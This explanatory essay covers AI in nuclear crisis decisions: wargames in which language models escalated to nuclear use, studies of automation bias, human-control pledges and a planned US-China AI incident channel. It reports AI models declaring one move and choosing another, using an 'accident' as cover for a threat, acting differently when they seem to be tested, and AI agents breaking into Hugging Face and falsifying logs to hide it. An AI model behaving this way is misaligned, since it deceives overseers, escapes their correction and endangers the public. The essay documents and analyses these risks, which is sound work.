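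In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) built a more elaborate game at King's College London. Three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of two nuclear-armed rivals in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both players announced what they intended to do, then privately chose an action that could be different. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The program sometimes replaced a player's choice with a more violent one and told only that player that this was an accident.

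At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meaning smaller ones for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose an option just below all-out war, and the accident rule raised it to that level. No player chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. After one side threatened or carried out a nuclear strike, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

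GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. The deadline limited the number of turns, not the time within each turn, so this is not direct evidence about decision time. The model's situation was more like that of a leader who will lose a war within days than one with seven minutes to answer a missile warning. Payne also notes that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so the games cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios.

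The accidents bear more closely on crisis channels. At least one occurred in 86% of the games, and the affected player sometimes treated the mistake as an advantage. In one game Claude wrote in its reasoning that the accident might "provide cover" for a deliberate nuclear threat. A person could reason the same way, but designers of crisis lines hope the side at fault will hurry to explain. Players' announcements matched their actions only about 70% of the time, and Claude's matched much more often when little was at stake than after the fighting had turned nuclear.

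In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) found far less nuclear use with a simpler test. They wrote 151 scenarios, varied the country and the wording, and gave every version to eight models five times, producing about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2% of answers, but they either threatened to use them or used them in 8% to 23%, depending on the model.

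GPT-5.2 was tested in both studies, and it used nuclear weapons in 64% of Payne's games but almost never in the scenarios of Jensen and colleagues. Part of the gap arises because a player has many chances to use them during a game. But a player with a 2% chance of nuclear use on each of 16 turns, about the average length of Payne's games, would use them in only 28% of games. Different rules probably explain the rest. Payne's players were competing to win and could lose everything, while Jensen and colleagues asked for one recommendation and kept no score.

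The benchmark's other main result was that the models' answers were inconsistent. When researchers asked a model the same escalation question five times, it gave the same answer every time in only 43% of cases, and in 24% it chose a nuclear option at least once and a non-nuclear one at least once. The models also recommended nuclear threats or use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States, though Jensen and colleagues caution that some of this gap may reflect real differences in doctrine. The answer choices did not include asking for more information or sending the other side a private message, so the test could not show whether a model would think of using a hotline.

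Such games reveal little about governments, whose officials have families, rivals and parliaments to answer to and have not used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Payne himself writes that "no one proposes that LLMs should make nuclear decisions", and AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* is sceptical of the whole genre, which it puts at scores of grant-funded studies. The developers have also released newer versions of the models Payne used. The games are more informative about the advice a chatbot might give. If staff in a crisis asked one for options, the answer could depend on the wording, the run and the model, and an official who asked only once would not know that.

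Comparisons with people would help. In 2024 Max Lamparth and colleagues gave models and national security experts the same US-China crisis, and Jensen and colleagues report that the models' answers could be more aggressive. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) likewise gives models the briefings and choices that human players had received. But a model may also behave differently when a question looks like a test, and *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, as the title of a 2026 paper has it. (Alignment means that a model behaves as its makers intend.)

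### People who take a machine's advice

A person will usually stand between the software and the weapon, so it matters whether people accept the software's advice too readily, which researchers call automation bias. They use the term algorithm aversion when people reject good advice because a machine gave it. Kahn and colleagues tested for both in 236 cadets at the US Army academy at West Point and 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. Each person identified a target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change the answer. Defense One (2026) reports that the cadets were less than half as likely as the public to follow the algorithm's advice when it was wrong.

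A larger experiment found more distrust than deference. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) describes a test of a replica of a real military targeting system on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to the abstract on Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), participants were wary of the machine's advice, especially when a strike would harm many civilians. Shereshevsky, who ran the study with two colleagues, reports that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers, but that this difference disappeared when the researchers supplied more detail.

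Neither study put anyone under the pressure of a missile warning. The cadets were students, not serving officers, and took a survey with a median length of 12 minutes for a small amount of course credit. The finding about detail is also a concern, because people will trust a system more if it explains itself well, even when its explanation is wrong. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more automation errors with software that was consistently accurate than with software whose accuracy varied. People might therefore be less likely to question a warning system that had been right for ten years.

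Distrust of automated systems can also cause deaths. In 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues note that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but that the crew rejected that result under stress.

### Promises to keep humans in control

Governments have responded mainly by promising to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for this in Lima on 16 November 2024, the first time their two countries had agreed on the point. The United States, Britain and France had gone further in 2022, when they promised human control over all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The word "informing" extends their promise to the warnings and briefings that precede a decision,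 where AI is more likely to be used, whereas the Lima statement covers only the decision itself.

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have made some such promise, according to Jensen and colleagues, who add Russia, India and Pakistan to the four above. The exceptions are Israel, which does not admit to having nuclear weapons, and North Korea. A 2022 North Korean law provides for an "automatic" nuclear strike if an attack endangers the command of its forces, but does not say whether a machine or an officer would carry it out. Russia's promise is complicated by a Soviet system, known in the West as Dead Hand, that was built to pass on launch orders if an attack killed the leadership. By most accounts, the system left the last step to a duty crew.

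In December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on military AI by 159 votes to 2, with Russia and North Korea against. A year later it adopted one on AI in nuclear command, which urged human control and won more than a hundred votes. The United States and Russia voted against it, although both accept the principle of human control. They probably objected to other states setting rules for their arsenals.

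In 2026 Washington and Beijing made a broader but looser promise. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI (Lawder and Chiacu). He added that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" (Frudd). VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included the agreement, and Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that neither government has explained how it would work. The Chinese state news agency reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to ensure that AI "remains under human control" (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026).

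If a single drone strike does not count as a major action, the agreement does not affect most current uses of AI. Existing American rules have a similar gap. Rosen and Anderson-Samways note in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the Pentagon's main directive on autonomy covers weapons but not software that analyses intelligence, proposes targets or ranks options for a commander. Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June 2026 to protect human judgement in such decisions, but Congress has not passed them.

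A rival cannot check any of these promises, because satellites can count missile silos but cannot show whether an officer really considered the machine's advice. The promises still have some use in a crisis, because each leader can assume that a nuclear launch by the other side was either somebody's decision or an accident, and can ask which. The promises are of little use for conventional forces, where a drone may well do something that nobody ordered.

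### A line for AI incidents

That possibility has led to the newest kind of crisis channel. On 25 September 2026, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a "communication channel" for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Both governments published the commitment, and ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. The American text uses "super intelligence", the term the Trump administration now prefers, while the Chinese text uses "AI". Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the next meeting was due by November.

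The channel was still being set up that month. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, paraphrases Bessent as saying that the two countries "are establishing" a direct line so that either could promptly warn the other of a serious incident. He also expected them to compare ways of testing advanced models before release.

Such a line might carry reports of accidents like two recent ones. Nearly 700 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) built on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide it, according to a Reuters report cited in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

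If a company's software broke into another country's power grid or military network without orders, the government there would see an attack from the first country's computers. The first country's government could explain what had happened only if the company had noticed the break-in and reported it. Paul Triolo, a China specialist at a consulting firm, told VOA that both countries would first need rules requiring companies to report serious incidents, then an agreed threshold for telling each other, and technical staff to do it. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution said that an incident affecting nuclear command should go quickly to both leaders. Routine cases could stay with the technicians, much as launch notices stay with duty officers.

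A state that had ordered a cyberattack could also falsely claim that its software acted without permission. That claim would resemble what Russian officers said about Wagner's fighters in Syria in 2018. It would be more believable if the sender stopped the program at once and supplied technical details that let the victim find and remove it. An attacker would be reluctant to hand over those details, but so would an innocent government if they revealed how its best models work. Triolo expects the line's durability to depend on how the two sides protect such information.

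Autonomous military systems raise the same problem but leave even less time to respond. A drone that fires without orders could start a fight within seconds, and existing agreements barely cover this. The Soviet-American accord of 1971 applies only to nuclear weapons, and the 1972 rules for incidents at sea exclude unmanned aircraft. The American notification centre already handles notices of cyber incidents, so Washington and Moscow could add a format for autonomous systems without building a new channel. Washington and Beijing have no such centre and would have to build their new channel from scratch. Neither government has said whether that channel would cover military systems.

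Earlier talks on AI between the United States and China show how this could fail. In Geneva in May 2024, the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* expresses hope that the new dialogue will avoid this mismatch. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, Beijing treated the talks partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, while Washington treated them as risk management. A dialogue meant to steady the relationship is also easy to suspend when relations sour, as happened when China suspended military talks in 2022.

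Treasury Secretary Bessent, whose office doesn't usually run crisis lines, was to lead the talks planned for September. They would be the first official US-China talks devoted only to AI in Trump's second term, according to *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026). Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that without agencies able to test models, set thresholds and follow up, the leaders' approval will produce "a channel rather than a process". *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the two governments need a habit of talking before the first emergency. They could begin with a small exchange, such as a weekly test message and a short notice whenever a company on either side loses control of a program that has reached the internet.
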